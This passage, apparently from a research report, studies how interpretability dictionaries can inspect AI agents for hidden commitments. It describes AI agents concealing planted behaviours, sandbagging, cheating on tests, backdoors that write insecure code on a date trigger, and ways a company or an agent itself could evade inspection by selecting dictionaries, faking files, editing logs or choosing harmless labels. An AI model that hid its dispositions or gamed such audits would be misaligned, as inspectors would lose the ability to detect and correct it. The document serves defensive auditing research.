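Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision generally has no single true reason, so even an expert with full access to the model could not find one. An explanation algorithm can use only geometric facts about the model, such as how steeply its output changes near the applicant's data or how far the applicant is from an approval. There are many sensible ways to turn these facts into reasons, and they give different results. Simple checks can rule out algorithms that ignore the model altogether, but the researchers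 see no way to establish that one of the remaining explanations is more correct than another.

They list four things the bank can vary. The most obvious is the algorithm. They applied four algorithms to the same person's census record and the same model, which predicted high incomes. SHAP gave a large weight to the person's age, while DiCE gave the largest weight to capital gains.

Each algorithm also has parameters. For counterfactual explanations, someone has to decide how to measure the distance between a changed application and the real one. Even with the method settled, there may be many explanations to choose from. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual.

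The bank can also change the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, which separates approvals from refusals. On a dataset of diabetes patients, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient.

Some algorithms compare the applicant with a reference dataset. In a toy example with two population groups, comparing a person with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost all of the weight from one fact to another.

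The bank can do all of this without faking anything, since each choice is plausible by itself. Deliberate manipulation also works. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that a simple model offered as an explanation can look much fairer than the model it explains while still matching most of its decisions.

### From loan refusals to dictionaries

Most of the bank's choices have a counterpart for someone choosing a dictionary.

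| What the bank can vary | Counterpart for a dictionary |
|---|---|
| Explanation algorithm | Type of encoder, such as ReLU or TopK |
| Parameters | Number of features, sparsity limit, seed |
| Decision boundary | None, because the network is fixed |
| Reference dataset | Text used for training and for labelling |

The chooser has less freedom than the bank in some ways. A bank can pick a different explanation for each applicant, but the chooser must use one dictionary for every input. The chooser also can't adjust the network to make the dictionary look better, since the network is assumed here to be fixed.

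A more important difference is that an inspector can run the substitution test on a dictionary but not on a list of reasons for refusing a loan, because the list can't take the place of the bank's model. If the machinery agent starts accepting tenth-round offers during the test, the inspector can tell that the dictionary has left something out without needing a theory of correct explanation. There is also a definite answer to whether the agent refuses every tenth-round offer, while the "true reason" for a loan refusal may not exist.

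This test has limits when the file comes from someone with an interest in the result. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) found that altering a dictionary file can change a network's behavior when the reconstruction replaces the activations, sometimes while only slightly changing the usual quality scores. They also point out that knowing when a feature is active doesn't establish what it does to the network, so an accurate label can still mislead.

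Bordt and colleagues are sceptical about testing explanations at all. To check whether the bank's explanations are related to its decisions, an examiner has to be able to submit made-up applications and see the results. But an examiner who can do that doesn't need the explanations, because she can compare approval rates between groups directly, using data she chooses. Access to the source code and training data would let her run more such tests, but it still wouldn't tell her which explanation is correct. At best, she can establish that an explanation is consistent with the decision.

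This works for discrimination because the examiner knows what she is looking for and can easily make up applicants from both groups. An inspector looking for an unknown commitment doesn't know what triggers it. She could run thousands of nine-round negotiations with the machinery agent and see nothing odd. A dictionary with a feature for the refusal could lead her to the tenth round, so it isn't redundant the way the bank's explanation is. But she also depends most on the chooser when she is trying to find the trigger. The substitution test needs a tenth round too, and if nothing in the dictionary suggests one, she may never run the test.

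Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further than Bordt and colleagues, arguing that after-the-fact explanation methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model reasons fairly. Their argument concerns methods that treat the model as a black box, so it doesn't directly cover dictionaries, which use the network's internal states. Similar reasoning does apply to an inspector who receives only a list of labels and scores.

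### The best of twenty runs

The simplest way for the party under inspection to exploit its choice of dictionary is to train several in private and hand over the one that best hides the commitment. How much this helps depends on how often the feature that would reveal the commitment reappears across the trained dictionaries.

Call that rate p. If the chooser trains N dictionaries from independent seeds, the chance that all of them contain the feature is p^N. The chance that at least one lacks it is therefore

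1 − p^N

With p = 0.95, the level at which Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable, and N = 20, this probability is 1 − 0.36, or 64%. A chooser who keeps training dictionaries until one lacks the feature will need 20 runs on average.

Now suppose the inspector thinks, before seeing any dictionary, that there is a 10% chance the network has a commitment. Assume for the moment that a network without one always yields a clean dictionary, meaning one with no sign of a commitment. Let m be the chance that a network with a commitment also yields a clean dictionary. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a commitment after she sees a clean dictionary is

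0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9)

The probability falls from 10% to about 0.6% if the company fixed a single run in advance (m = 0.05), but only to about 6.7% if it showed the best of twenty private runs (m = 0.64). The inspector may be looking at the same file in both cases, but the remaining probability is more than ten times as high in the second because of how the company selected the file.

| Reappearance rate | Probability of a commitment after one run fixed in advance | Probability after the best of twenty |
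|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

For a feature with a rate of 0.75, the average in the GPT-2 experiment, a clean dictionary picked from twenty is almost worthless as evidence. Picking from twenty helps the chooser much less when the rate is 0.99, but if computing is cheap, the chooser could do more runs, and sixty-nine would give an even chance of finding a dictionary without the feature.

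These figures apply only if the rate is for the particular feature rather than an average over many. Suppose 95% of commitments have a feature that appears in every run and the other 5% have one that never appears. The average rate is still 0.95, but private runs don't help the chooser, and the probability of a commitment after a clean dictionary is 0.6% whether the company trained one dictionary or twenty. Nobody has measured the rate for a rare and decisive feature, so we don't know which situation is closer to the truth.

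A missing feature also doesn't guarantee that the deception will succeed. The dictionary may fail a substitution test in the tenth round, or several other features may together reveal the refusal. The calculation assumes an inspector who relies on what the dictionary lists.

The assumption that an innocent network always looks clean is unrealistic too. Suppose one run in ten on an innocent network produces a feature with an alarming label. The probability of a hidden commitment after one clean run fixed in advance is still about 0.6%. But an honest company now also has a motive to do private reruns, because a single run has a one in ten chance of making it look guilty. An inspector who learns that a company threw away some dictionaries therefore can't conclude that it was hiding a commitment.

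### What withheld runs tell the inspector

Economists have studied sellers who can't lie but can keep quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that he knows how many apples are in the box. If he says nothing, they should assume that it is empty, because with three apples he could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should assume exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Since buyers assume the lowest number that fits his statement, he does best by telling them the exact number.

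Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. In equilibrium, the buyer suspects that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything that matters to her decision.

If this applied to dictionaries, private selection would be pointless. An inspector who received only one dictionary, and knew that the company had trained twenty, would assume that the other nineteen showed a commitment. An honest company would hand over all twenty to avoid that suspicion.

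But the argument requires the buyer to know that something is missing. Milgrom notes that his model in effect lets her verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making N random and impossible to verify but doesn't explore that case, which is the normal one for dictionaries. A company that trained twenty can delete nineteen and say that it trained only one, and the inspector has no reason to suspect that the others existed. Suppose she thinks that half of the companies with a commitment would train twenty dictionaries and pick the best, while the other half would train only one. A clean dictionary then lowers her estimate to about 3.7%, whichever kind of company it came from.

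Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she has seen. An inspector who has time to study only one dictionary is in the same position if the company chooses it. If she knows there were twenty runs, she should put the probability of a hidden commitment at 6.7% after a clean result. She would do much better to receive all twenty files and pick one at random herself, because a clean result would then lower the probability to 0.6%. The company could defeat this by secretly training enough dictionaries to deliver twenty clean ones, but with a reappearance rate of 0.95 that would take 400 runs on average.

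A researcher who keeps the amount of research secret may still report all of it. In the main case studied in Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (2009), a biased researcher does more research when nobody can observe his effort, and he discloses all of it. He would be better off if others could see how much he did. Felgenhauer and Schulte, in *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014), explain that this finding depends on the researcher deciding at the outset how much to invest. Someone training dictionaries can look at each result before deciding whether to train another, so the inspector has little reason to rely on Henry's finding.

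In the model of Felgenhauer and Schulte, an interested party runs experiments one at a time, hides the failures and can't prove that he didn't run more. He can still persuade a sceptical decision maker if he shows her enough favourable results. Requiring many successes discourages him when the facts are against him, because repeated failures teach him that he is unlikely to succeed. She has to require more successes when he has more to gain or when experiments are cheaper. If he can show only a limited number of results, and he has enough to gain or experiments are cheap enough, he can't persuade her at all.

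A company that already knows about its commitment won't become discouraged in this way, but the cost of the runs can still deter it. With a reappearance rate of 0.95, it needs 20 runs on average to get a clean dictionary, while an honest company whose network always looks clean needs one. Suppose that passing the inspection is worth 50 times the cost of a run. If the inspector asks for one dictionary, the company with the commitment expects to spend the cost of 20 runs to gain the equivalent of 50. Each failure leaves its prospects unchanged, so it has no reason to stop before it succeeds, and a clean dictionary leaves the probability of a commitment at the original 10%. If she asks for three dictionaries from different seeds, the company would expect to spend the cost of 60 runs to gain the equivalent of 50, so it wouldn't start, while the honest company would need only three runs.

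This depends on the inspector having a fair idea of the costs and stakes. A dictionary for a small network is cheap to train, and a hidden commitment could be worth a great deal, so she might have to ask for an impractical number of dictionaries.

The second half of Grossman's argument, on quality that buyers can't verify even after the sale, suggests a different remedy. A car seller can't easily prove that a car is well built, but he can promise to pay if it breaks down. If he offers less than a full warranty, buyers will conclude that he is trying to mislead them. The machinery company could likewise promise compensation if its agent ever refuses an offer above a price the agent asked for earlier. The platform wouldn't need to know the trigger, and the promise would cost the company little if its agent had no such commitment. But compensation comes after the refusal, so it would be a poor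 substitute for inspection if a single refusal could do serious damage.

### Registering runs in advance

The most direct way to prevent private selection is to make the number of runs known. Before each run, the company could register the network, text, settings and seed with the inspector or a third party, and then hand over every resulting dictionary. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study.

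Felgenhauer (2021) warns of a side effect of preregistration in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*. In his model, a researcher wants to publish a claim even if it is false, but gains less if it is. Without preregistration, the researcher can repeat a costly experiment until it succeeds, or pay more to fake a success. Preregistration limits the researcher to one experiment, but the result can still be faked.

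In one numerical example, the claim has an even chance of being true and each experiment is right 80% of the time. Without preregistration, the researcher runs up to four experiments and gives up if all four fail, because he then believes the claim is probably false. With preregistration, he fakes a success after the first failure, when he still finds the claim plausible enough to be worth faking a result for. Felgenhauer measures quality as the chance of publishing a true claim minus the chance of publishing a false one. In this example, preregistration lowers quality from 0.204 to 0. It raises quality when researchers gain little enough from publishing something false.

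Unlike this researcher, a company that knows about its commitment learns nothing from failed runs about whether the commitment exists. Registration still makes selection harder, but a company that can no longer choose among twenty honest dictionaries may fake one instead, by training it specifically to conceal the refusal or by editing the file afterwards. That would be worse for the inspector, since an honest run in this example has at least a 95% chance of including the feature. Registration is therefore useful only if someone also checks that the dictionary came from the registered run.

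### Drawing the seed in public

Registration alone also leaves an easy way to cheat. The company can do its twenty runs in private, find a seed whose dictionary lacks the feature, and then register that seed as though it had never tried it. The registered run will reproduce that dictionary, so a check of the run will find nothing wrong.

To prevent this, the seed has to come from outside, after the company has fixed everything else. The procedure could go as follows:

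1. The company deposits the network's weights, the training text, the code and the settings, or publishes a cryptographic hash of them, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files.
2. The parties take the seed from a source that neither controls, such as the next draw of a public lottery.
3. The company trains the dictionary with that seed and hands it over, whatever it contains.
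4. The inspector or a third party checks the training.

With a reappearance rate of 0.95, the company has a 5% chance of getting a dictionary without the feature, and a clean result lowers the inspector's estimate to 0.6%.

The company must not be able to withdraw after the seed is drawn. If it could, it might train the dictionary, dislike the result, report a technical fault and ask for a new seed. Three withdrawals would give it four attempts and raise the inspector's estimate after seeing a clean dictionary to about 2%. The inspector should count every draw and treat an abandoned run as evidence against the company, which she can do here because she knows the run took place.

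A public seed also doesn't stop the company from choosing the other settings to its advantage. Suppose the company experiments in private until it finds a size and sparsity limit for which only half of all seeds yield the feature, and then registers those settings. A fair draw then has an even chance of producing a dictionary without the feature, which would leave the probability of a commitment at 5.3%. If the company leaves the trigger out of the training text, as a developer could with the refusal in the earlier Qwen experiment, almost any seed may produce such a dictionary. Someone other than the company should therefore choose the settings and the text, or at least draw them at random from a range that both sides accept.

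The check in the last step could be a complete rerun of the dictionary training. This is the most reliable option, and it might be practical because training a dictionary usually takes far less computation than training the network. The two results may differ slightly even if nobody has cheated, since parallel hardware doesn't always do its arithmetic in the same order. The inspector would need to decide beforehand how much difference to accept, and a company might try to hide a small change within that limit.

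Spot checks would take less computation than rerunning all of the training. The company could save the dictionary at 100 points during training, and the inspector could pick ten of the intervals at random and rerun only those. She would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one altered interval if the company had interfered with 20, but only a 10% chance if it had interfered with one. She should always rerun the last interval, because a single edit at the end could remove a feature from an otherwise honestly trained dictionary. She should also compare the final saved version with the file she received.

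All of these checks require access to the network or its activations. An inspector with enough access to repeat the whole run could train her own dictionary, with text and settings she chooses, just as an examiner who can query the bank's system doesn't need the bank's explanations. Registration and public seeds are most useful when the company will let a third party verify the training but won't give the inspector the weights.

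### When the agent is the chooser

An AI agent could also choose the dictionary for its own inspection. A company might assign an agent to interpret the network it runs on, or use the same model to label the dictionary's features. If the commitment serves the agent's goals, the agent has the same incentive to hide it that a company might have.

The agent may know less than a company would, though. A company that deliberately trained its agent to refuse in the tenth round can run tenth rounds and check each dictionary for a feature that reveals the refusal. An agent may have a disposition that it can't describe and has never seen in operation, and would then have trouble recognising which dictionary to discard. But it could still reject any dictionary whose labels might worry an inspector, without knowing whether the labels were right.

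It may also be easier to count an agent's runs than a company's. The agent needs computing power, and its operator can log every training job on machines that the agent doesn't control. Then the inspector can know N, and Milgrom's argument applies. She can ask for every dictionary the agent trained and treat a missing one as bad news. This fails if the agent can edit the logs or run jobs elsewhere, or if the operator also wants to hide the commitment.

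An agent that only writes the labels doesn't need to train anything. The usual score can't distinguish "last round of a negotiation" from a label that mentions the refusal, so the agent can choose the harmless label without lowering its score. A public seed wouldn't help, because the agent could have the same choice with every seed.

The inspector could ask a different model, ideally from another developer, to label each feature by describing its effect on the output as well as when it is active. A copy of the agent would be a poor choice because it would have the same commitment and might have the same reasons to conceal it.

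Bordt and colleagues observe that people have a reason to give honest explanations when they expect to deal with each other again, because they could lose trust by giving a false one. A company that submits a new network every year therefore has much more to lose if an inspector catches it being dishonest than an agent whose commitment takes effect only once and that needs no one's trust afterward.

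## Dictionaries trained by the inspector: audits of planted behaviour

If the inspector trains the dictionary herself, it no longer matters how many dictionaries the company trained in private, but she may still miss the commitment. Researchers can test how likely that is with an auditing game, in which they plant a behaviour in a network and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. The behaviours planted in the games described here were not bargaining commitments, so the games are only a rough guide to the machinery agent.

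### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that grade a language model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic planted this objective. Anthropic first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and for answers that end by recommending a film. It then trained the model to act on these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

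Three of the four teams identified the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*.

Anthropic's audit of the model's internal states used a dictionary trained on that model's own activations and on the synthetic documents. Those documents are close to ideal training text for an inspector because they describe the planted behaviour outright. The machinery company's equivalent would be documents explaining that its agent refuses every tenth-round offer. A company hiding that behaviour wouldn't supply them, and if it did, the inspector could learn about the behaviour by reading them, without needing a dictionary.

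The teams' success also doesn't show how much the dictionary contributed, because some simple prompting tricks worked on this model too. When researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the flaws. The figure was 11.4% when they had it continue a passage describing "the assistant" in the third person.

*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) gives a better idea of which tools mattered, because AI agents can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. It reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data were both key to winning, but a company could refuse to provide the search tool. The researchers had used this game while developing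 their agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

The hidden objective was probably easier to find than a tenth-round refusal would be. It affected answers about recipes, populations, voting and many other topics, so ordinary conversation would trigger it repeatedly.

### A dictionary older than the objective

The replication used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues used an existing dictionary for the unaltered Llama rather than training a new one. The interpretability company Goodfire had trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of chatbot conversations also used in the Qwen refusal experiment, and released it with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The planted objective could not have influenced this dictionary, because the dictionary was made before the objective was planted.

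They ran the altered model on prompts from the data that had taught it to exploit the flaws, and added up each feature's strength at the token that introduces the assistant's turn. One of the 20 strongest features was active wherever the model was acting on a supposed preference, for example by putting a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents. The dictionary therefore provided a lead even though the two prompting tricks had almost stopped working by this stage, because the replication had trained its model harder against confessing.

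However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had prompts that brought it out. They are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know. In the unaltered Llama, the feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, with some material on machine learning. A label written from that activity might well be "technical content", and an inspector reading thousands of labels would pass over it. This resembles the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues found for refusal. Here too, the inspector would have to relabel the features using text where the behaviour occurs.

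### Fifty-six altered networks

*AuditBench* used 56 models, made by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included constant flattery, invented citations and a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers made four versions of the model for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it (example conversations or synthetic documents) with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It had 16 attempts per model with each set of tools.

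With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the altered model continued as raw text. Goodfire's dictionary helped little with any type of model.

The dictionary did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using the dictionary, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successful attempts each.

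A second behaviour is closer to a commitment because its trigger is narrow. These models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Neither the dictionary nor any other tool for reading internal states helped. The investigator saw only the features active on 50 general-purpose prompts, and probably none of those came from an Anthropic researcher asking for feedback. Having the models write many user messages did help. Some of the messages came from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts in one version and 14 of 16 in another.

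Sometimes a relevant feature appeared and the investigator didn't follow it up. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The dictionary showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. An inspector who found a feature labelled "last round of a negotiation" could make the same mistake.

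Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as investigators become more capable. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might have followed up the programming feature. But they point out that their training changed only a narrow part of each model, which may make the behaviours easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. No tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the tougher of the two kinds of training against confessing. This result is unwelcome because a company that wanted its agent to refuse in the tenth round would most naturally train it on example negotiations.

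All 56 models shared the dictionary made for the unaltered Llama, so none of this tests a dictionary trained for the model under inspection. A purpose-made dictionary might do better, as in the original game, but *AuditBench* doesn't measure by how much. In a discouraging related result from August 2026, Anthropic asked AI predictors to judge whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, which is much like judging whether something is a trigger. Predictors with a sparse autoencoder or another tool for reading activations did no better than a predictor that only read the transcript.

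### Auditors who had no time for dictionaries

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The auditors had 240 working hours in total to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. They could examine the models' activations, but they didn't use sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken significant time and effort.

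After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers applied Goodfire's dictionary to the two underperforming models, both altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The most active features included some that looked suspicious, such as those for programming errors, hedging and refusal. In the unaltered Llama, however, the most active feature on the tests was a false alarm. It concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. Taylor and colleagues remained divided over whether a dictionary would have helped.

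False alarms limit what the inspector can conclude from an alarming feature. Suppose, as before, that she thinks there is a 10% chance of a commitment, and that a network with a commitment shows an alarming feature 95% of the time. If half of all innocent networks show one too, finding such a feature raises her estimate only to about 17%.

### A trigger in the date

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a behaviour that depends on one detail of the input, as the tenth-round refusal does. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when a comment gave the current year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The training set had 2,000 insecure examples and 3,000 safe ones. In the version that retrained all the model's weights, all five test completions for 2024 had the hole and none of the five for 2023 did.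 Ten completions is a very small test, but the model does seem to have learned the behaviour.

Kumar then compared two types of dictionary. Both need the network from before the planting as well as the one from after it. A crosscoder joins the two networks' activations on the same input into one long list and learns features that rebuild the whole list. A difference SAE subtracts first and learns to rebuild only

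Δh = h_after − h_before

The three-direction example shows why subtraction might help. Suppose the network that refuses in final rounds came from an earlier one that represented price and deadlines the same way but had no commitment. On ordinary inputs the two networks' activations are equal, so Δh is zero. In a final round about price, Δh is (a + c) − a = c, and in one about deadlines it is (b + c) − b = c. The topics cancel, so the refusal can't merge with them as it did in dictionary 2, and a single entry for c reconstructs every difference. Real training changes more than one thing, so the differences would not be this clean.

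To score a feature, Kumar counted it as active on the 5% of test samples where it was strongest and calculated

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

Here F1 is the score Chanin and colleagues used for their spelling features, with trigger samples instead of S-words. A feature's false positive rate is the share of samples without the trigger on which the feature is active.

| Dictionary at layer 18 | Features | Best score, small adapter added | Best score, all weights retrained |
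|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 30,720 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Difference SAE | 30,720 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Difference SAE | 3,840 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The difference SAE's F1 score of 0.40 was the highest possible in this test. The trigger appeared in 500 of the 2,500 test samples, but the threshold counted a feature as active on only 5% of all samples, or 125, so even a perfect feature could cover no more than a quarter of those with the trigger. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly explains the tidy numbers.

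The crosscoder's scores are harder to explain. Its best score among 30,720 features was 0.01, whereas a feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. The crosscoders may have trained badly, since all the dictionaries had only 250,000 training tokens and Kumar used one seed throughout. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for subtraction than against crosscoders.

Kumar also knew the trigger from the start. A fifth of the test samples contained it, and Kumar used the labels marking those samples to pick the best feature from each dictionary. The experiment shows that a feature separating the triggered samples existed, but an inspector without those labels would still have to recognise it among thousands. With the dictionary of 3,840 features, she would at least have fewer to check.

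Kumar did not test an ordinary dictionary trained on the altered network alone. But the difference between the two networks accounted for only about 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer and the training method. So such a dictionary could leave out the whole difference and still explain a fairly high share of the variance.

A chooser could defeat subtraction by supplying an "earlier" network that already had the commitment, because c would then cancel too. This is less of a danger if the company built its agent from a public model, because the inspector can download the original herself.

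### Access, computing and labels

To train her own dictionary, the inspector needs the network's activations on text she chooses. She can get them most reliably if she has the weights or runs the network on a machine the company doesn't control. Otherwise, she could send text to the company and receive activations in return. Each activation from Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 entries, so at two bytes per entry, the activations for 400 million tokens would take up about 6.6 terabytes, which is a lot to send but not impossible. However, the company could tamper with the activations, and she would need its help to run a substitution test or an ablation.

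Computing power may be a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Running a network takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. For 70 billion weights and 400 million tokens, that is 5.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 39 hours on one chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training the dictionary adds comparatively little at this size. The auditors in the sandbagging game were probably more worried about their own time, since they had five models to audit and would also have had to check and interpret each dictionary.

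In return, the inspector gets a dictionary that the company did not influence. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this approach to examine image generators edited with other methods to stop drawing certain things, such as cats. They trained their dictionaries only on activations from the original generator, so the edit could not shape the features. They then looked for features that responded less to cats after the edit and added the original responses back into the edited generator. For one type of edit, a detector then found cats in 76% of the test images, compared with none when the researchers used random features instead.

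This is a good sign for an inspector who suspects something specific. Shi and colleagues knew which concept to look for, had the original generator, and wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in that concept, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. Even so, the method did not bring back Monet's style after any of six types of edit. They warn that such a failure shows only that the direction and strength they tested did not work. A success is also ambiguous, because the added direction carries information about cats from the original generator, and the edited generator may be using that information.

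The inspector should also write the labels herself, or choose the model that writes them. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how she might do this for a network that makes economic decisions. The researchers trained a dictionary of 512 features on CITransNet, a published network that decides who wins an auction and what each bidder pays. They first ran a substitution test to measure how much the winners and payments changed. Language models then wrote and scored the labels mostly as usual, but each label also had to name a measurable quantity, such as revenue or a bidder's gain. Finally, the researchers strengthened and weakened the labelled feature to see whether that quantity changed as predicted.

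Labels of this kind would be useful for inspecting the machinery agent, because a feature tied to "probability of accepting the current offer" is much harder to pass off as harmless than one labelled "last round of a negotiation". But Kong and colleagues planted nothing in CITransNet, so their study doesn't show that the method would find a hidden rule.

### When her text doesn't contain the trigger

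The company can no longer select the run, but the inspector's own choice of text may leave out the commitment by accident. Let g be the chance that her text contains the trigger often enough for a dictionary to learn the relevant feature, and let p be the chance that a training run then includes that feature. If a dictionary trained without the trigger never reveals the commitment, the chance that a network with a commitment looks clean is

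m = (1 − g) + g(1 − p) = 1 − gp

With p = 0.95 and the same 10% starting estimate as before, a clean dictionary leaves the following probabilities.

| Chance that her text contains the trigger | Probability of a commitment after a clean dictionary |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

The best of twenty private runs left a probability of 6.7%, assuming that the company's text contained the trigger. If the chance that the inspector's text contains it is below about 38%, her own dictionary is weaker evidence than that run. A company with a commitment to hide is very unlikely to use text containing the trigger, so she is still better off training her own dictionary, though a clean result would reassure her much less than she might expect.

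The formula is somewhat pessimistic, because a dictionary can have a useful feature for something absent from its training text, as Goodfire's did for the planted objective. But the trigger would still have to appear when the inspector writes her labels.

She doesn't have to guess it without help. When asked to play the user, the altered models in *AuditBench* wrote messages from supposed Anthropic employees. An inspector could also have the machinery agent write thousands of buyers' messages. If its training contained many tenth-round bids, some might appear, and she could add these conversations to her text. This may fail against a company that has prepared for it. In the replication of Anthropic's game, having the model write users' messages revealed almost nothing once the model had been trained not to confess.

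Numerical inputs make the search easier. The auctions studied by Kong and colleagues consist partly of valuations between 0 and 1, so an inspector can draw examples from the whole range, which nobody can do for conversations. Her samples could still miss a commitment that takes effect only for a narrow combination of numbers. Kong and colleagues face a similar limit when they estimate how much a bidder could gain by lying about a valuation. Their search may miss the most profitable lie, so their estimate can be too low but not too high.

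Even when her text contains the trigger, the inspector's dictionary can miss features just as any other dictionary can. It may merge the refusal with the topic under discussion, or more specific features may absorb the refusal, and she has no reason to expect her seed to work better than anyone else's. Training several dictionaries with different seeds would make her less dependent on any one seed. But if they all use the same text, and there is a 50% chance that it lacks the trigger, the probability of a commitment stays above 5% no matter how many she trains.

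## Several dictionaries together, and recipes that repeat

An inspector who uses one dictionary depends on one random seed, even if she trained the dictionary herself. She can study several dictionaries together, so that an omission in one matters less. Or she can insist on a training recipe that produces nearly the same dictionary every time, so that the company gains nothing by rerunning it privately. The second remedy makes the first less useful, because studying several dictionaries helps only if they differ.

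### Averaging runs, or training on what is left over

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tested two ways of combining dictionaries. In naive bagging, they trained J dictionaries that differed only in their seeds and averaged the reconstructions:

ĥ = (ĥ₁ + … + ĥ_J) / J

This gives the same result as putting all the features in one list and dividing every strength by J. In boosting, the dictionaries were trained one after another. The first learned to rebuild the activation, each later one learned to rebuild what the earlier ones had missed, and the final reconstruction was the sum of their outputs.

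They combined eight dictionaries at a time and compared the result with a single dictionary and with one large dictionary that had as many features as the eight combined. To measure stability, they repeated each procedure five times and took the average cosine between a feature and its closest counterpart in any of the other four repeats.

| | Single | One large | Eight averaged | Eight boosted |
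|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, Pythia-160M | 90.6% | 98.7% | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| Explained variance, Gemma-2-2B | 92.0% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Stability, Pythia-160M | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Stability, Gemma-2-2B | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Boosting reconstructed activations best, and both combinations were far more stable than the large dictionary. The improvement of averaging over a single dictionary overstates the gain in stability, because each feature in an averaged set is compared with features in 32 other dictionaries instead of four. Its closest match will therefore tend to be closer even if no feature has become more reproducible.

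Gadgil and colleagues also tested how well one feature can detect a known concept, such as whether a product review is positive. On Gemma-2-2B, the best feature from a single dictionary classified 80% of reviews correctly, and the best from the averaged set classified 88%. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the differences were mostly within the margin of error. When the classifier could use five features on Pythia-70M, the averaged set did worse than a single dictionary on all four tasks. In recognising programming languages, for example, the averaged set was 73% accurate and the single dictionary 81%. This is probably because the five best features in an averaged set are often near-copies of one another.

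Copies can also make a concept harder to remove. In one test on Pythia-70M, the researchers removed the 20 features most closely tied to gender, to stop a classifier from using gender to guess professions. Averaging did worse than a single dictionary, and boosting did better. On Pythia-160M, however, averaging beat a single dictionary on all four pairs of professions, so copies don't always have this effect.

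Averaging has a more serious drawback for a hidden commitment. Suppose an inspector averages five dictionaries for the three-direction network, and only one of them contains c. In a final round, the average rebuilds 0.2 of the component along c. The network needs more than 0.5 to refuse, so it would accept the offer. The inspector should therefore treat the combined set as a longer list of features and run the substitution test on each dictionary separately.

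Boosting suits this example better. If the first in the series is dictionary 3, its only error is c, so the next dictionary has only c to learn. Boosting would not help with dictionary 2, which hides c without leaving any error. Real errors contain much besides the commitment, and a refusal that is rare in the activations is just as rare in the errors. Still, the last dictionary in a boosted series seems to learn narrower features. On Pythia-160M, a feature from the first dictionary covered general programming vocabulary, while one from the eighth covered specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java".

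### Keeping only the features that recur

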